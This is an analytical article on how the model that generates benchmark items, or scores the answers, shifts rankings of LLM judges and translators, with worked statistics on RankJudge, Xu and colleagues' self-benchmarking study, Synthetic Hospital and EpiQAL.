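The team converts each model's strength θ to an Elo rating, R = 400 log₁₀ θ + 1500, so a 400-point lead means ten times the strength. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest rating at 1959, followed by GPT-5.5 at 1867, and the lowest rating is 762. The 92-point gap between the top two makes Gemini about 1.7 times as strong, so on a pair that GPT-5.5 would get right half the time, Gemini would be right 63% of the time.

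### The second generator

The second version used Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) instead of GPT-5.5 as the generator, with source documents from the same pool and the same prompts, checks and judges. To save money, the team generated only 150 pairs. Of these, 131 passed the checks, and 107 remained after the team removed the unanimous ones. They then fitted the ratings separately on each set.

The team checked the published pairs by hand and removed the hardest ones, but did neither for the new pairs. This probably matters little. When the team put the hardest 5% back into the published set, the resulting ranking had a rho of at least 0.997 with the original.

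The paper's appendix shows the result as a slope chart. A line joins each judge's rank on GPT-5.5's conversation pairs, on the left, to its rank on Opus 4.7's, on the right. Two lines cross whenever two judges change order, so the number of crossings is the number of reversed judge pairs in Kendall's tau. The two generators have the steepest lines of those the team describes.

| Judge | Published rating | Rank on GPT-5.5's pairs | Rank on Opus 4.7's pairs | Rank change | Squared difference |
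|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1959 ± 80 | 1 | 1 | none | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1867 ± 65 | 2 | 7 | down 5 | 25 |
| Opus 4.7 | 1510 ± 43 | 11 | 3 | up 8 | 64 |
| The other 18 judges | 762 to 1724 | | | | 39 in total |
| All 21 judges | | | | | 128 |

Each generator does much better on the pairs it wrote. The team calls this a self-preferential bias, but the name could mislead. GPT-5.5 wrote both conversations in every published pair, so it can't have favored its own prose over another model's. Its advantage is in finding flaws it planted itself.

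*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested for the opposite problem, that judges overlook their own model's mistakes. The researchers induced errors by hiding contradictions in source documents, then compared how the matching judge and the other judges treated the same answer. They found no robust evidence that judges broadly miss such errors in their own model's answers. The two results are compatible, since neither shows judges being lenient toward their own model.

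### Two judges account for most of the change

The sum of squared differences in the table follows from the published correlation. With 21 judges, n(n² − 1) is 9,240, so

rho = 1 − D/1540.

The team reports a rho of 0.917. D, the sum of squared rank changes, must then be 128, the only even value that gives this rho after rounding. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 contribute 25 + 64 = 89, or 70% of D. Their moves also push other judges up or down a place. If the other 19 judges had kept the same order among themselves, D would still have been 94 and rho 0.939.

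Kendall's tau supports a similar conclusion. The published value of 0.810 corresponds to 20 reversed pairs out of 210. The team also recalculated both coefficients without the two generators in the ranking.

| Judges included | D | rho | Reversed pairs | tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 21 | 128 | 0.917 | 20 of 210 | 0.810 |
| Without GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 | 24 | 0.979 | 8 of 171 | 0.906 |

Twelve of the 20 reversals therefore involve at least one generator. The ranks match this count, because GPT-5.5 fell behind Opus 4.7 and four other judges, and Opus 4.7 overtook seven judges besides GPT-5.5. Of the 210 pairs, 39 include a generator, and 31% of those reversed, compared with 5% of the rest.

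Removing Kimi-K2 from *EvolMem* also raised a correlation, but Kimi-K2 was chosen after the results showed it had moved most. In this case, there was a reason to single out the two generators before looking at the results.

### How a high rho can hide a large error

The rho of 0.917 between the two rankings suggests that most of the 21 judges rank about the same with either generator. But one judge ranks second or seventh, and another eleventh or third, depending on which model wrote the dialogues.

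This is because one judge's move changes rho less in a longer ranking. Kimi-K2's five-place rise in *EvolMem* lowered rho by 25/56, or 0.45, before counting the models it displaced. GPT-5.5's five-place fall among 21 judges lowers rho by 25/1540, or 0.016. Even if the best judge fell to tenth and the nine behind it each moved up one place, rho would be 0.94.

The coefficient doesn't help much in choosing between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 leads by 357 points on the published set, which makes it almost eight times as strong on the Bradley–Terry scale. Their margins of error are far from overlapping, so this isn't one of the near-ties that caused much of the reordering in *EvolMem*. Opus 4.7 leads on the other set. Each model wrote one of the sets, so neither comparison is neutral.

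A better estimate ranks each generator only on the pairs the other one wrote. GPT-5.5 comes sixth of 20 on Opus 4.7's pairs, and Opus 4.7 comes tenth of 20 on GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.5 still ranks higher, but by much less than in the published ranking.

The low published rank of Opus 4.7 surprised the team, because the smaller Sonnet 4.6 was well ahead of it. They tried four revised prompts, but none raised its accuracy to that of Sonnet 4.6 or the earlier Opus 4.6. They concluded that its capability was the limit, probably because the newer model decides for itself how long to think and often stops too soon. That may well explain why it does worse than Opus 4.6 on the same pairs. But the comparison used only pairs written by GPT-5.5, and Opus 4.7 came third on pairs it wrote itself, so its low rank doesn't measure its general ability to judge conversations.

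The published ratings also give a rough idea of the size of each generator's advantage. If the other judges' ratings had stayed the same, GPT-5.5 would have had to lose about 170 to 200 points to fall behind four judges besides Gemini, and Opus 4.7 would have had to gain a little over 200 to pass all but one. The two advantages could therefore be about equal, even though GPT-5.5 moved five places and Opus 4.7 moved eight.

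The evidence of a rating change is stronger for Opus 4.7 than for GPT-5.5. Margins of error should be about 2.5 times as wide on 107 pairs as on 652, since √(652/107) is 2.47. Combining the margins from both sets gives about ±115 points for the change in Opus 4.7's rating and ±175 for GPT-5.5's. Opus 4.7's rise is well outside its margin, while GPT-5.5's fall is only about as large as its margin.

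### Did the other 19 judges really stay put?

RankJudge concludes that the choice of generator "does not materially shift any other judge's ranking." The Spearman's rho of 0.979 and Kendall's tau of 0.906 look like good evidence for this. The squared rank changes sum to only 24, so none of the 19 judges moved more than four places within that group, because a move of five would add 25 on its own.

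Whether eight reversals are few or many depends on how many would have occurred with the same generator. Judging that requires a *same-generator baseline*, the correlation between the rankings from two independent sets of pairs written by one generator. *BenchBrowser* does something similar by repeatedly drawing two independent samples of equal size from one benchmark and averaging the tau between the resulting rankings. *RankJudge* could have repeatedly set aside 107 of GPT-5.5's pairs at random and compared the ranking on those with the ranking on the other 545.

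RankJudge also measures how stable the ranking is when verdicts are missing. With a random 10% of the verdicts, rho with the full ranking was above 0.95, while tau reached 0.95 only with half of them. The second set has 16% as many pairs as the first, so going by these figures, the smaller sample alone could account for a correlation of 0.979 between generators.

This is only a partial guide because each random subset is part of the full data it is compared with, which raises the correlation. The team also drew individual verdicts rather than whole conversation pairs. A tenth of the verdicts is about two per pair, spread over most of the 652 pairs, so it covers a wider range of conversations than 107 new pairs can. The ranking was clearly less stable with less data. For the biomedical pairs alone, 10% of the verdicts gave a rho of 0.786.

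The published ratings allow a rough estimate of the missing baseline, which is the number of judge pairs that would change order if GPT-5.5 had written the 107 new conversation pairs. If errors in the ratings follow a normal distribution, two judges' chance of changing order depends on the gap between their ratings and on their margins of error. That chance is almost one in two for GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4, which are 6 points apart, and practically zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro and gpt-oss-20b. Summed over all 171 pairs of judges, the chances give about 12 expected reversals if the judges' errors are independent, and about 8 if they correlate at 0.5.

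The switch to Opus 4.7 produced 8. By this estimate, the new generator reordered the other judges no more than a new set from the old generator would have.

That supports the team's conclusion, but a small effect could easily go unnoticed. The judges in third to ninth place are so close that their intervals all overlap. Gemini 3 Flash is third with 1724 and GPT-5.4 is ninth with 1631. On 107 pairs, the margin of error for a judge in this group would be about ±120 points, more than the 93 points between third and ninth. If a generator lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score by 50 points, the judge would drop from third to sixth, and this experiment couldn't distinguish the drop from noise.

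Close Bradley–Terry ratings can be fragile even with far more data. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the most influential votes on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people choose between two models' answers. Removing two of 57,477 votes changed which model came first. Both votes were unlikely losses to models ranked 43rd and 45th. This is a worst case because the researchers picked the votes for their effect. They also found that rankings are more fragile when the ratings are closer.

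A larger second set would determine most of the ranking. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for machine learning on tables that contain text, derives the expected tau between two independent benchmarks of equal size. As the benchmarks grow, the expected disagreement shrinks exponentially, at a rate that depends only on the two models hardest to tell apart. Among the 19 judges, those are probably GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4. A few thousand new conversation pairs might still not show which is better, but few readers would need to know.

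Other changes to *RankJudge* help put the effect of the generator in proportion.

| What changed | rho | tau |
|---|---|---|
| The generator, leaving out the two generators as judges | 0.979 | 0.906 |
| Judges no longer have to name the flaw type | 0.968 | 0.895 |
| A random-walk rating replaces Bradley–Terry | 0.94 to 0.95 | 0.82 to 0.85 |
| The generator, with all 21 judges | 0.917 | 0.810 |
| Judges score each conversation separately from 1 to 10 | 0.809 | 0.660 |

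The random-walk rating uses the same verdicts as the Bradley–Terry rating but gives more credit for solving conversation pairs that strong judges got wrong. Changing only the formula reversed the order of a larger share of judge pairs than the new generator did among the other 19 judges. Asking judges for separate scores had an even larger effect, although both rankings in that comparison came from the same 100 conversation pairs.

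### The checks on the second set

GPT-5.5 was both generator and verifier in the published benchmark. The appendix describes the checks as unchanged in the second version but doesn't name the model that ran them. GPT-5.5 probably remained the verifier while Opus 4.7 wrote the conversations.

If GPT-5.5 still checked the pairs, Opus 4.7 rose eight places just by writing them. GPT-5.5 may also have kept a small advantage on the second set, because a pair could survive only if GPT-5.5 found the planned flaw and no other. Its fall to seventh would then understate how much it had gained from both writing and checking the pairs in the published version. If Opus 4.7 also took over the checks, the experiment changed the writer and the verifier together, and their effects can't be separated.

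The checks also let through 87% of the pairs by Opus 4.7 but 68% of those by GPT-5.5, so the mix of flaws may have changed. Of GPT-5.5's 174 pairs with a disorganized answer, only 44 passed the check for following the plan, and 30 were left at the end. If Opus 4.7 was better at writing this kind of flaw, its set would contain more such pairs.

Such a change could affect some judges more than others. The weakest judges label a large share of all flaws as evasion, so they would score higher on a set with more evasions and lower on one with more disorganized answers. Only eight reversals occurred among the 19 judges, so any such effect must have been modest or offset by other differences.

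Two generators are also limited evidence about generators in general. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were both leading models at the time, and a weaker model might plant cruder flaws or mislabel more pairs. Good judges' scores could then be closer together, so even small effects would change their order.

A generator's advantage probably doesn't extend in full to other models in its family. Haiku 4.5, another Anthropic model, had a published rating of 1505, 5 points below Opus 4.7. A gain of 200 points, like the one Opus 4.7 seems to have had, would have moved Haiku 4.5 up five places among the 19 judges, but it can't have moved more than four. With 107 pairs, a smaller advantage for the whole family remains possible.

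## Translation tests written by Gemini, GPT and Claude

In *RankJudge*, both generators did better on the conversation pairs they had written, even though their verdicts were scored against an answer key. In the many benchmarks without a key, the model that writes the test often scores the answers too, so its advantage could come from either the writing or the scoring. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, by Wenda Xu and colleagues, first posted in September 2025, separated these two effects.

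Their main task is translation, not dialogue, though they extend the work to open-ended prompts like those people enter on Chatbot Arena. Translation suits the purpose because existing automatic metrics imitate human ratings, so a program that isn't one of the models being tested can do the scoring.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 source texts per language direction, and all three translated every text. Xu's team focused on languages with little text online, such as Bemba (spoken mainly in Zambia) and Aymara (spoken in the Andes), because these models translate the major languages almost perfectly. On the Chinese-to-English tests, every model averaged above 5.5 out of 6, and no model led by more than 0.05 points on the test it wrote.

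The team adapted its prompts from *Zero-shot Benchmarking* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025), which describes a method that needs only one prompt for writing a test and another for scoring it. Each writing prompt sets a random topic, subtopic, style and length, so the model writing the test might have to produce a short, humorous text about urban planning.

### Separating the writer from the scorer

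In the first condition, a model only writes the test, and the metric MetricX-QE scores the translations. In the second, the model only scores, and the source texts come from FLORES-200, a collection written by people. In the third, the model does both. When a model scores, it rates each translation from 1 to 6.

In *MetricX-24*, Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) trained mT5, a multilingual language model, to predict the scores that human raters had given to translations. The resulting metric outputs an error score from 0 to 25, where lower is better. Its QE ("quality estimation") version reads only the source text and the translation, so it needs no reference translation.

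Google makes both this metric and Gemini. If the metric scored Gemini's translations slightly too high on all three tests, that advantage would largely cancel out of the bias measure below. The metric's successor would be harder to consider neutral, because *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) replaces mT5 with Gemma 3, which is more closely related to Gemini.

The metric's accuracy is a bigger worry. *SSA-COMET* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared metrics with human ratings of translations into African languages. For English to Luo, MetricX-24 without a reference had a Spearman correlation of 0.329 with the human ratings, compared with 0.757 for ratings by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Results may differ for translation into English. If the metric's errors are random, they push every model's average rank toward the middle, so the first condition probably understates the writer's advantage.

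### How the bias measure works

For each source text, the team ranks the three translations and then averages each model's ranks over the whole test. The bias is

bias of A = A's mean rank on its own test − A's mean rank on the other two tests.

First place is rank 1, so a negative number means that a model ranks better on tests it wrote itself. The measure captures only generator self-preference when an outside metric is used for scoring, but it also includes any preference the model has for its own translations when the model scores them.

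The next table gives the mean ranks for Bemba to English in the third condition, where each model both wrote and scored its test.

| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.52 | 1.70 | −0.61 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.21 | 1.18 | 1.54 | −0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.64 | 1.93 | 1.17 | −0.62 |

Claude's mean rank is 1.17 on its own test and (1.64 + 1.93)/2 = 1.785 on the others, so its bias is 1.17 − 1.785, or about −0.62. (The paper's own figures are −0.591, −0.202 and −0.617. The small differences probably arise because the mean ranks in the table come from resampling.)

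Each model comes first on its own test, with a 95% interval that doesn't overlap those of its rivals. Comparing each pair of models only on the test that neither wrote gives a fairer ranking. GPT-4.1 beats Gemini on Claude's test and beats Claude on Gemini's test, while Gemini beats Claude on GPT-4.1's test. This puts GPT-4.1 first, Gemini second and Claude third, so Claude moves from last to first on its own test.

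Ties distort the individual biases. Three untied ranks add up to 6, but the Gemini column adds up to 3.85, so Gemini must be giving many equal marks, and tied translations must all be getting the better rank. This pulls every rank in its column toward 1. Subtracting each column's average before comparing changes Gemini's bias from −0.61 to −0.39, GPT-4.1's from −0.20 to −0.36 and Claude's from −0.62 to −0.67. The average over the three models stays at −0.47.

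Spearman's rho isn't much use here because with three models it can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and two random orders would reach 0.5 or more half the time. Rho is 0.5 between the rankings from Gemini's and GPT-4.1's tests, −0.5 between GPT-4.1's and Claude's, and −1 between Gemini's and Claude's. The mean ranks are more informative. For example, Claude trails the leader by 0.75 on GPT-4.1's test and leads by 0.37 on its own.

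### Scoring matters more than writing

Averaged over the directions into English, the biases are as follows.

| The model's job | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the test only | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 | −0.15 |
| Scores only, on human-written texts | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 | −0.35 |
| Writes and scores | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 | −0.37 |

(A second table in the paper has −0.174 instead of −0.124 for Gemini as the writer, which would barely change the average.)

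Xu's team concludes that the two sources of bias compound each other, but the evidence for this is weak. All three models have a larger bias when they write and score than when they only write. Compared with scoring alone, however, only Claude's bias grows, while Gemini's and GPT-4.1's shrink, and the average barely changes, from −0.35 to −0.37. This comparison is loose because the scoring-only condition uses different texts, as the team acknowledges. Scoring seems to contribute more to the bias than writing does.

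Experiments by Pombal and colleagues support the same conclusion. They had seven models write English chat prompts and the same seven judge the answers, in all 49 combinations. For each combination, they measured the percentage of pairs of evaluated models ranked in the same order as in Chatbot Arena's human ranking. The best and worst prompt writers differed by 8 percentage points on average when the judge was fixed, and the best and worst judges differed by 13 when the prompt writer was fixed. Part of the larger gap comes from the smallest judges, which agreed less with the human ranking regardless of which model wrote the prompts.

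The grid also shows that the writer's effect can depend on the judge. Qwen judges often agreed better with people on prompts written by other Qwen models than on prompts written by Claude. Pombal and colleagues suspect that a judge more reliably gives its verdict in the required format when a model from its own family wrote the prompt.

A judge can also favor other models from its own family. In *CSWBench* (2026), a benchmark for creative writing that mixes languages, GPT-5.6-Sol was one of the judges. Relative to human ratings, it favored texts by two other GPT models about as much as its own. Removing only a judge's judgments of its own texts would therefore leave much of the bias in place.

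A judge may score its own answers higher because they are better, and this can be mistaken for bias. *Beyond the Surface*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues, accounts for this by comparing a judge's scores with gold judgments, which stand in for an answer's true quality. MetricX-QE has a similar role in the writing-only condition, to the extent that it is accurate.

### Can writing the test change the ranking by itself?

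Xu's team states that test writing alone can flip a ranking. The average biases make this plausible for close rivals only.

MetricX-QE gives decimal scores, so ties should be rare, and a model's rank on a text is one plus the number of rivals that beat it. GPT-4.1's bias of −0.239 means its loss rates against its two rivals fall by 0.239 in total on its own test, or about 12 percentage points each. A rival that beats GPT-4.1 on 56 of 100 texts elsewhere would beat it on only 44 of 100 texts written by GPT-4.1, so GPT-4.1 would move ahead of that rival. Claude gains less than 5 points per rival, so it could overtake only a model that was almost level with it.

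An average can hide a larger shift in one language, so other reversals are possible. But Claude's rise from last to first in the Bemba table occurred when it also scored the translations. On the tests that neither model wrote or scored, it ranked about 0.4 of a place below both rivals. A writing bias of −0.093 looks too small to close that gap, although the two figures come from different scoring methods.

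### Why a model might translate its own texts better

To explain the result, Xu's team proposes that each model has a recognizable way of writing, even when the prompts demand variety, and handles text written that way better than its rivals do. There is good evidence for the first part. The team measured similarity with chrF, which counts the short sequences of characters two texts share, and found that texts in Bemba and Aymara resembled other texts by the same model more than texts by its rivals.

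The models also differ in how varied their vocabulary is. The type–token ratio is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words, so a repetitive text has a low ratio. Texts from all three models had lower ratios than human-written texts. The models' averages also differed widely, by 1.49 standard deviations between Gemini and Claude and by 0.78 and 0.66 for the other two pairs.

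The differences mostly disappear in English. Claude's English texts for translation into Bemba had a similarity of 36.85 with one another, 36.75 with Gemini's and 36.47 with GPT-4.1's. The writing bias mostly disappears too, averaging +0.024 for Gemini, +0.054 for GPT-4.1 and −0.076 for Claude when the models wrote in English for translation into other languages. This fits the proposed mechanism and suggests that the result may not carry over to English test dialogues. But translating out of English differs in other ways, so the source language may not be the only cause.

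Some of the low-resource texts are broken. Xu's team counted a text as degenerate if it repeated four-word sequences at least ten times. This was true of 22.3% of Gemini's texts, 5.8% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's. In one Aymara text about cell phones, Gemini repeated a single word dozens of times. Gemini's translation of that text left out the repetition and ended with a normal sentence about "carrying out various other activities."

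The team takes such repairs as a sign that a model can compensate for its own flaws, but the published percentages correspond to very few texts. Of Gemini's 89 degenerate texts, the repetition survived in 77 of Gemini's translations, 81 of GPT-4.1's and 84 of Claude's. Gemini repaired four more texts than GPT-4.1 and seven more than Claude, out of 400 in all. Even if each extra repair won a comparison, Gemini's mean rank would improve by less than 0.03. On GPT-4.1's 23 degenerate texts, GPT-4.1 did no better than Gemini and slightly worse than Claude. Self-repair can explain only a small part of the bias, and it can't explain Claude's bias at all.

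Xu's team found that models write easier source texts when they must also supply a reference translation. This is probably because they avoid sentences they can't translate. Their vocabularies also become more alike, with the gap between Gemini and GPT-4.1 falling from 0.78 to 0.11 standard deviations. Asking for a reference can therefore change the test, even if the scorer never uses the reference.

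Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, tested the role of style more directly, using questions with checkable answers. To allow for differences in difficulty, they divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of models. They then compared this ratio on a test the model had written and on one written by humans. Across seven models, the ratio was higher on the models' own tests by an average of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. The researchers then isolated three possible causes.

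| Source of the advantage | How they isolated it | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | The model rephrases human-written questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Choice of questions | The model's questions, rephrased and answered by another model | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wrong answer keys | The model answers human-written questions, and its answers become the key | 0.092 | 0.055 |

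The last cause is the largest because a model that makes a mistake in the answer key tends to repeat it when taking the test, and the mistake then counts as correct. (The three parts needn't add up to the total, since they come from separate experiments.) MetricX-QE scores translations without an answer key, so only style and content can help the model that wrote the test. This is consistent with the fairly modest writing-only bias.

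### Filtering for more varied texts

If repetitive writing causes the bias, more varied tests should reduce it. Xu's team chose three groups of 50 from each model's 200 texts: those most similar to the model's other texts, those least similar, and a random sample. They measured the combined bias from writing and scoring the tests for translation from Aymara and Bemba into English.

| Texts kept | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
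|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar | −0.400 | −0.280 | −0.685 |
| Random | −0.342 | −0.256 | −0.616 |
| Least similar | −0.250 | −0.265 | −0.600 |

The difference between the most and least similar texts was statistically significant for Gemini and Claude but not for GPT-4.1. The random sample is the more useful comparison for someone building a benchmark, because nobody would deliberately keep the most repetitive texts. Compared with the random sample, filtering removed about a quarter of Gemini's bias, almost none of Claude's and none of GPT-4.1's.

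Gemini also wrote by far the most degenerate texts. The filter may have helped mainly by removing those, in which case a simple check for repeated phrases would give much of the same benefit. Filtering the source texts doesn't change the scorer, so it can't be expected to remove a model's bias toward its own translations. Because the team selected from existing texts, the groups may differ in subject or difficulty as well as in variety.

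Pombal and colleagues increased variety at an earlier stage by adding more attributes to the writing prompt. This improved agreement with the human ranking by more than 6 percentage points, while going from 100 to 500 prompts added only about 2.5. They measured accuracy across all the ranked systems, though, so the improvement doesn't necessarily mean that the generator lost any advantage.

### Models that neither write nor score

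Self-preference matters less when the model that writes the test isn't one of the models being ranked. Xu's team also had three open-weight models translate the Bemba tests, and Gemini, GPT-4.1 and Claude again each wrote and scored one test.

| Translator | Mean rank on Gemini's test | On GPT-4.1's test | On Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.125 | 1.110 | 1.160 |
| Mistral Large | 1.675 | 1.623 | 1.630 |
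| Qwen3 32B | 2.335 | 2.558 | 2.285 |

All three tests rank the models in the same order, even though both the writer and the scorer change. Gemma has no visible advantage on the Gemini test, although both are Google models. The models are about half a place or more apart, so these results don't show that more closely ranked models would keep their order.

The paper reports that biases are generally small, except for GPT-4.1's bias toward Qwen3. But in the mean ranks, Qwen3 places 0.25 of a rank worse on GPT-4.1's test than on the other two. The GPT-4.1 and Claude columns in the paper's bias table seem to be swapped, because recalculating the biases from the ranks gives the published numbers, apart from rounding, when those columns are switched.

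The study's extension to Chatbot Arena prompts is closer to ordinary chatbot use. A generator receives a language, topic, difficulty, style and description of the imagined writer, then produces a question for a chatbot. One English prompt is a riddle in verse about finance in London, and a Bemba prompt asks about fashion design in Zambia. A language model then marks the answers from 1 to 6 for accuracy, completeness, clarity and similar qualities. Xu's team found self-bias in this task as well. MetricX-QE only scores translations, so the team couldn't use it here to separate the effect of the model that wrote the prompts from the effect of the model that scored the answers.

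Other researchers have looked for a writer's advantage in tests scored by program code or against a fixed answer. For *DevBench* (2026), a code-completion benchmark, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 each wrote 684 tasks. A regression that controlled for each model's strength and the difficulty of each generator's tasks found no systematic advantage in pass rates when the generator came from the same company as the model being tested. In *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026), where models look for anomalies in a text, none of four model families came first on its own test.

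Such comparisons need to account for question difficulty. *BenchBench* (2026) found that most model families did slightly better on computer science questions written by their own family, but Claude and Qwen3 models did worse. This can happen without any bias in the models answering the questions if their family writes harder ones.

Averages can also hide large effects for individual models. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) tests agents that use external software tools. On average, models scored only 0.5 percentage points higher on tasks written by their own model family. But GLM-5.1 scored 71.9 on its family's tasks and 46.4 on the rest, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 18.5 points lower on its family's tasks than on the rest. GLM-5.1 ranked second overall with a score of 50.3, but without its own family's tasks it was level with the third-place model.

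## Three benchmarks rewritten from the same source material

A second generator can replace very different amounts of a test. It may only reword the material, so that every correct answer stays the same, or it may go back to the source documents and write new questions with new answers. If a rewording changes the ranking by more than noise would, the wording is responsible. After a full rewrite, the cause could also be that the test covers different facts, or that the new answer key contains different mistakes. (Mistakes in the key were the largest source of a generator's advantage in the experiments by Yuan and colleagues.)

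Three teams have tried this on their own benchmarks. *Synthetic Hospital* (Park, Chen and Dettmers, 2026) kept the answers and replaced text in the patient records. *EpiQAL* (Wei, Min and colleagues, 2026) had a second model write new questions about research articles from the same journal. *RoleConflictBench* (Shin, Song and colleagues, 2025) regenerated a set of short stories and tested both generators on both versions.

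### New notes for the same patients

*Synthetic Hospital* contains the records of 1,268 invented patients, made from practice questions for medical exams. Kimi 2.5 extracts the diagnoses and findings from each question, and ordinary software matches them to standard medical codes. An algorithm then combines two to eight questions about similar people into one patient with several visits. One man, for example, arrives with a perforated appendix, returns eight months later in a diabetic crisis, and ends up in intensive care with respiratory failure eight months after that. The correct answers follow from the extracted diagnoses and findings, which are fixed before Kimi writes any of the record. (The exception is a task about medical imaging, for which a language model writes the reference answer.)

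Park and colleagues had GPT 5.3 rewrite the text that Kimi 2.5 Thinking had written for 100 patients. The diagnoses, findings, laboratory values, order of events and correct answers stayed the same. Four models then did four tasks on both versions. They listed the patient's diagnoses, summarized the record, retrieved the passages relevant to the diagnoses, and worked out from a terse scan order what the doctor wanted to learn.

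The team published only the score changes for these patients, so the table shows each model's score on the benchmark's public set of 200 patients, with the change after the rewrite in parentheses. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Diagnosis | Summary | Retrieval | Imaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi 2.5 Thinking | 0.732 (+0.025) | 0.532 (−0.004) | 0.811 (−0.074) | 0.517 (−0.032) |
| GPT 5.3 | 0.703 (−0.010) | 0.489 (−0.003) | 0.833 (−0.144) | 0.518 (−0.012) |
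| Opus 4.6 | 0.615 (+0.003) | 0.550 (+0.003) | 0.816 (−0.087) | 0.473 (−0.020) |
| GLM 5 | 0.657 (−0.021) | 0.484 (+0.027) | 0.798 (−0.058) | 0.505 (−0.041) |
| rho between the two versions | 0.80 | 0.80 | −0.40 | 0.80 |

If Kimi had benefited from reading its own prose, it should have lost ground when GPT 5.3 wrote the dialogues instead. Opus 4.6 and GLM 5 wrote neither version, so their average change shows how much the difficulty shifted. Compared with that average, Kimi gained 0.034 on diagnosis, lost 0.019 on summaries and stayed within 0.002 on the other two tasks. Its average gain was 0.003, so there is no sign that reading its own prose helped. By the same measure, GPT 5.3 lost an average of 0.018 on its own version, mostly because of retrieval.

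Because the patients and answers stay the same, this is a good test of whether familiarity with a writing style affects scores. But the rewrite changed only part of the text, since most of each record comes straight from the exam questions. Kimi had made up a profile for each patient, planned the visits, and revised the account of the current illness in notes after the first visit. In those revisions, Kimi could add one or two opening sentences but no new findings. The two versions share so much text that they should produce similar scores even if models favor their own style.

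The profiles also add background conditions and home medications. GPT 5.3 wrote new ones, so a patient may have had different drugs and chronic illnesses in the two versions. The diagnosis score allows for this by ignoring conditions that appear in the record but not in the answer key. In retrieval, though, the extra text is in the passages that models have to rank, which might be one reason that task became harder.

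Rewriting the dialogues while keeping the labels fixed also can't reveal an advantage that comes from the labels. Kimi decided which findings in each exam question were important, and the summary task rewards models for including those findings. If Kimi tends to agree with its own earlier choices, it benefits equally in both versions. In the public set, Kimi ranks first of ten models on diagnosis and second on summaries, and this experiment can't show whether its role in the labeling helped.

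### A drop that was not uniform

All four models scored 0.058 to 0.144 lower on retrieval after the rewrite. Park and colleagues describe this as a uniform shift in difficulty that favors no model.

Rho was −0.40, which for four untied models means that four of the six pairs changed order. The ranking changed because the models lost different amounts. The average loss was 0.091, but GPT 5.3 lost 0.053 more than that and GLM 5 lost 0.033 less. These differences are large for this task, because only 0.035 separates the best of the four models from the worst on the public set.

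The researchers plausibly attribute the reordering to small gaps between models, a coarse score and few test items. The retrieval score is the share of relevant passages among a model's top five, so for one patient it moves in steps of 0.2, and each model's result on a task rests on only 48 to 135 items. After correction for multiple tests, Opus 4.6's drop was the only statistically significant one, even though GPT 5.3's was much larger. But if the data are too noisy to show that the retrieval ranking changed, they also can't show that a ranking this close would hold.

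The three coefficients of 0.80 are also weak evidence. With four models and no ties, a rho of 0.80 means that one pair of neighbors swapped places, so none of the four tasks kept its exact order. Of the 24 possible rankings of four models, four have a rho of at least 0.80 with any given ranking: the identical ranking and the three that swap one pair of neighbors. Two unrelated rankings would therefore agree at least this well one time in six.

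Park and colleagues also planned an equivalence test, which checks whether a change is reliably smaller than a chosen limit, here 0.05. They report no results for it, and it wouldn't have settled whether the rankings hold. On both retrieval and imaging, the four models' public scores are less than 0.05 apart, so their order could reverse completely without any score changing by more than 0.05.

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tests the effect of wording more broadly, comparing models' answers to existing benchmark questions with their answers to paraphrases. Most models scored lower on the paraphrases, but the rankings largely held. This suggests that rewording mainly changes how hard the questions are, at least when the models' scores are far enough apart.

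### New questions, new answers

*EpiQAL* tests how well models understand research on the spread of disease. The generator reads an article from a journal on neglected tropical diseases and writes a multiple-choice question, the correct answer and several wrong options. Subset A asks for facts stated in the article, such as the outcome the World Health Organization recommends for judging deworming drugs. Subset B requires an inference from several findings. In subset C, the evaluated model doesn't see the article's discussion section and has to work out which conclusion the rest of the article supports. An answer counts as correct only if the model selects exactly the right options.

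Qwen3-30B-A3B (Alibaba) wrote the published questions, of which 475 to 479 per subset remained after checks. Wei and colleagues then had DeepSeek-V4-Pro write questions for a sample of 50 articles per subset. They compared 13 models' scores on the new questions with their scores on the full benchmark.

| Subset | Mean score, Qwen's questions | Mean score, DeepSeek's questions | rho, 13 models | rho without the three Qwen models |
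|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (facts) | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| B (inference) | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| C (conclusions) | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 1.00 |

DeepSeek's factual questions were easier than Qwen's and its other questions were harder, by 0.11 or 0.12 in each case. The rankings agree much more closely than the scores, and the researchers conclude that the order is largely preserved.

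They call the experiment a preliminary check because it has only one alternative generator and a small sample, and because they didn't compare how often models chose each generator's wrong options. The two sets of questions also mostly cover different articles. Comparing DeepSeek's and Qwen's questions on the same 50 articles would have removed one source of noise. The verification process may also have changed, since one of the three models that verified the original questions, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, went out of service during the project.

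### How much reordering does the old generator cause?

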